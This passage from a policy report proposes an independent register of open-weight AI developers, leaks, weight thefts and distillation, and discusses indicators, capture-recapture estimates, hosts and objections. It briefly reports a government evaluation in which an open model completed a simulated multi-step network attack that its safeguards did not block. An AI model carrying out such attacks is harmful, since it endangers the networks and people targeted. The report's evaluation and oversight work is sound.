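If the institute explained how it assigned countries, other people could recount the data by their own rules. Someone who considers AI21 Labs Israeli, for instance, could move it out of the American total. Volunteer groups and individuals would need separate codes.

The register should rate confidence in the act separately from confidence in who did it, because the evidence for the two often differs. Mistral confirmed that miqu was its model, so confidence that the leak happened is high. Confidence that a customer's employee posted it is only medium, because it depends on Mistral's unpublished investigation. An accusation of distillation would rate low if it came only from a competitor and medium if an independent source supported it. It would rate high only with an admission,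 a court finding or records that outsiders could check.

The register would still contain mistakes. Longpre and colleagues trained and paid annotators to describe the most popular models, and an expert who rechecked about a tenth of their labels found every field at least 90% accurate. At that rate, a register of 90 developers could have nine wrong entries in a single field. A register that small would allow two people to check each developer's type and country independently.

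### Indicators, and what would count as news

NTIA's 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* proposes choosing thresholds before the evidence arrives. In one example, evaluators would ask how much training someone needs to build a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to buy. Each combination of answers has its own list of possible responses, such as restricting the materials or the models. A register could use the same method for smaller decisions, including when to tell the public that something has changed.

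| Indicator | Update | What would count as news |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that start or stop releasing models | Every quarter | Twice the usual number of starts, or more stops than starts for two quarters in a row |
| Developers within six months of the best closed models | Every quarter | A change that remains if the limit moves to five or seven months |
| Confirmed leaks | Every year, with a notice for each leak | Four in a year, or one leak of a current leading model |
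| Confirmed weight thefts | As they happen | Any |
| Accounts banned for distillation | Every quarter, company by company | A large change under unchanged detection methods, along with a change in the number of organisations involved |
| Active repackagers | Every year | A doubling or halving |

The institute would need about a year of data before it knew the usual number of starts. If an average of five developers started each quarter, independently of one another, ten or more would start by chance in about 3% of quarters. The register would show stops late, because a developer that stopped in December 2026 would not leave it until December 2028. A growing number of dormant developers would be an earlier sign that more were stopping.

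In its November 2025 assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI wrote that an increasing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier. The indicator for developers within six months of the best closed models would put a number on such claims, but it needs a fixed test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. A six-month limit could therefore count several developers on public benchmarks but none on private ones. The gap may be smaller on public benchmarks because their questions end up in training data.

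The measured lag also depends on what is tested. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models were about 4.4 months behind in the length of tasks they could complete, while Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

The exact limit can also affect which developers count. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo as 177 days behind on 3 December 2026. Both are within six months, but Amazon only by about six days. With a five-month limit, only Moonshot would qualify. The institute should therefore publish each developer's lag in days and treat Amazon's place in the count as provisional.

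None of these measures covers cost. AISI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both always solved. At list prices, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An open model five months behind may still let an attacker make many more attempts for the same money.

The six known leaks since August 2022 average about 1.4 a year. If that rate held and leaks were independent, about 5% of years would have four or more by chance. The count gives a forgotten model the same weight as a company's best one, so a single leak of a leading model should be treated as news by itself.

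AI companies that report account bans should also report how many organisations they think are behind the accounts and when their detection methods changed. After a change, a company could run the old and new methods side by side for one quarter. If the old method found 1,000 accounts and the new one found 3,000, the institute would know the jump came from better detection.

### Estimating how many developers are missing

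Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch are marked. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate the number of developers by comparing lists of them.

Suppose one list has 60 developers, another has 45, and 30 appear on both. The register has then seen 60 + 45 − 30 = 75 developers. The first list contains 30 of the 45 on the second, or two-thirds. If it also contains two-thirds of all developers, the total is 90. Chapman's formula adds a small correction that matters most when the overlap is small:

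(60 + 1) × (45 + 1) / (30 + 1) − 1 ≈ 90

The register has therefore missed about 15 developers. The 95% confidence interval for the total is about 77 to 102. This interval assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a developer on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second.

Real lists are rarely independent, and the same three numbers can come from very different situations.

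| Situation | On both lists | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Both lists come from one hub, and 30 developers publish only elsewhere | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Both lists include the same 20 famous developers and a random selection of 100 obscure ones | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| The lists are independent, but 10 shared developers use different names on each | 20 | 133 | 90 |

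In the second situation, the hub has 90 developers. Lists of 60 and 45 drawn at random from those 90 would share about 30 names (60 × 45 / 90). The formula therefore correctly estimates the number of developers on the hub, but it cannot detect the 30 developers who never use the hub.

Fame has a similar effect. Suppose there are 120 developers, 20 famous and 100 obscure. Both lists include all the famous ones, but the first has 40 of the obscure ones and the second has 25. Chance would put about ten obscure developers on both lists, and the famous ones raise the overlap to about 30, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. The institute could correct much of this error by estimating the two groups separately. The formula then gives 96 obscure developers, or 116 developers in total.

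The data from Lambert and Brand and from Longpre and colleagues have both problems, because both teams worked from Hugging Face and focused mainly on popular models. Lambert and Brand's regional classification names only 24 organisations, none of them in South Korea, Switzerland or the UAE. A better second list could come from China's ModelScope, from national AI programmes or from the models that scientists name in their papers. Famous developers would still appear in all of these sources, so the result would be more useful as a minimum than a best guess.

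Capture-recapture fails for people who hide, because the formula assumes that everyone has some chance of appearing on each list, and a thief who never publishes a stolen model has almost none. Ten such thieves would not change the lists or the estimate. Lists of leaks also tend to draw on the same press reports, which inflates the overlap between them, while leakers and resellers who change names reduce it. Nobody could tell whether these two errors cancel out. The institute should publish an estimate for releasing developers, perhaps one for repackagers, and none for the other types.

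### What already exists

The nearest thing to a register of developers is Lambert and Brand's public list of about 1,500 language models, part of their ATOM project. Since July 2025 they have also recorded the downloads of every public model on Hugging Face each day. Longpre and colleagues offer a live dashboard that also covers images, sound and video. Epoch AI publishes a table of open and closed models with columns for country, accessibility and confidence, and Mozilla updates its report on open models and logs the changes publicly. These projects concentrate on models, so someone would still have to group the models by owner and add the dates when developers start and stop.

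Incident databases are organized by event. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, so it has an entry on the Stable Diffusion leak but could easily miss a leak with no visible victim, like miqu. The databases also use different terms. A register that copied the OECD's label "model theft" for distillation would record a theft of weights that never happened.

The US agency NTIA came closest to proposing an official register in its 2024 recommendation. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted, collect evidence about them, compare that evidence with thresholds, and act if the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. The evidence would include the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. NTIA also warned that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks, and that reporting duties could be expensive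 for small companies.

The government has carried out only parts of this plan. President Trump revoked the executive order behind NTIA's study in January 2025. CAISI continued to test open models, including Chinese ones, but no agency appears to have published the set of risks, indicators and thresholds that NTIA wanted. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). CAISI and AISI still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, so the instruction either allowed exceptions or took time to have an effect.

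ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. It was now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

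In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It had still not released the text in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Tests of American models would not cover models that Chinese developers release.

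**Government institutes.** AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. It treats the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

The Kimi K3 assessment shows what such an institute could add to a register. UK AISI and CAISI published it four days before Moonshot's planned release of the weights. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, which only closed models had done in the institutes' earlier tests. Its safeguards did not block the attempts. But in 41 tests of building an exploit, it never reached the most serious result, which the best closed models reached in 20 on average. A register could link to these findings in the field for an actor's most capable model. It would not have comparable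 results for every developer, because the institutes test only a few likely leaders.

**The Paris Call.** On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a declaration at a meeting France hosted. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups, and says others could still join. The later list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan, and nine companies, including Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

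The declaration's signatories call rapid alert systems essential and commit to sharing information about incidents, but the details are weaker. They "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI. They also plan to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. A theft of weights would probably count as a serious cyber incident, but an approved user's leak might not, and distillation probably would not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth.

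The declaration also provides for a public repository of evaluation methods and results. The repository could be useful to a register, but it would describe models rather than the people who leak or copy them. Neither the US government nor any Chinese developer has signed the declaration.

### Who could run it

| Possible host | What it can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | Downloads, linked accounts and deleted models | Sees only its own site and depends on the developers it would describe |
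| AI laboratory | False accounts and attempts to extract a model's reasoning | Competes with the companies it accuses |
| Government | Intelligence, court records and answers to subpoenas | Can keep findings secret or change them for political reasons |
| University or independent institute | Public data, and whatever others agree to share | Has no private records and often depends on short grants |

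A university or independent institute would be the best publisher, because it can explain its methods and doesn't sell models. It could begin by listing the developers that release models, which requires no secret information. Hugging Face could then supply the number of active repackagers without naming accounts, and AI companies could supply figures on bans. Governments could privately confirm or dispute a theft, and the publisher could record that a government had done so.

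This arrangement gives the suppliers some control over the results. A company could make the register misleading, even with correct figures, by sending them only in quarters that made its rivals look bad. The institute should therefore ask for figures on fixed dates and publish a blank when a company does not reply. It would also need several funders, since an AI company that paid most of the bills could end the project.

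CAISSI's experience is a good reason not to give the whole register to a government. A government could stop publishing it overnight, and outsiders would lose the old data as well as the new unless someone else had a copy.

### Objections

**Stigma for lawful developers.** A developer like Ai2 would not want to be listed alongside thieves, and a single list of "AI proliferators" would deserve this criticism. Two separate publications would answer most of it. One would simply catalogue developers, and the other would record confirmed or alleged cases of models being taken. Developers could also correct their entries before publication.

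Some risk would remain, because governments can use an accurate catalogue for purposes its makers dislike. For example, a list sorted by country would make it easier to add names to the US Senate's proposed Pentagon ban on Chinese models. But the names and headquarters of large developers are already public, so leaving them out would do little to protect those developers.

**Exposure of volunteers.** Many repackagers use pseudonyms, and some convert models that their employers or governments might disapprove of. Linking a person's accounts could reveal who they are, even if each account is public. A register should therefore follow Longpre and colleagues and assign no country to personal accounts. Once its maintainers have removed duplicates, they can delete the links between accounts and publish the total number of repackagers.

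That protection leaves the register with less detail about a few very active accounts, such as mradermacher. The institute could list accounts that large under their existing usernames, without trying to find out who runs them. That seems a fair exception, provided the institute sets the size threshold in advance and applies it to everyone.

Listing a leaked model in the register encourages people to look for it. The institute should publish an entry only after the owner has confirmed the leak or the press has reported it, and should leave out links, file names and BitTorrent identifiers. It could alert the owner and the main hubs privately on the first day. People copied LLaMA widely within days, so a public entry a month later would have added few downloads. Waiting could help more when almost nobody has noticed the leak, and the owner might then reasonably ask for a longer delay.

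**Trade rivalry.** Much of the existing evidence comes from people with a stake in the contest between the United States and China. Lambert and Brand built their data from work that Lambert first used, through the ATOM project, to argue for investment in open models. CAISI tests Chinese models and is part of the Commerce Department, which also decides which Chinese companies face export restrictions. Test results are soon used to support claims in the dispute. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's poor hacking scores support an American official's claim that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. The scores are weak evidence for that claim, because Moonshot may have trained the model less on hacking.

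The institute could reduce this bias by including reviewers from several countries, applying the same standard of evidence to everyone and printing each accused company's reply. The record of distillation would still be biased, because American companies have made nearly all the detailed accusations and Chinese companies publish no comparable figures about who copies their models. The list of alleged distillers would therefore be almost entirely Chinese even if developers everywhere distilled without permission. The institute should name the accuser in every entry and should not rank countries by the number of accusations.
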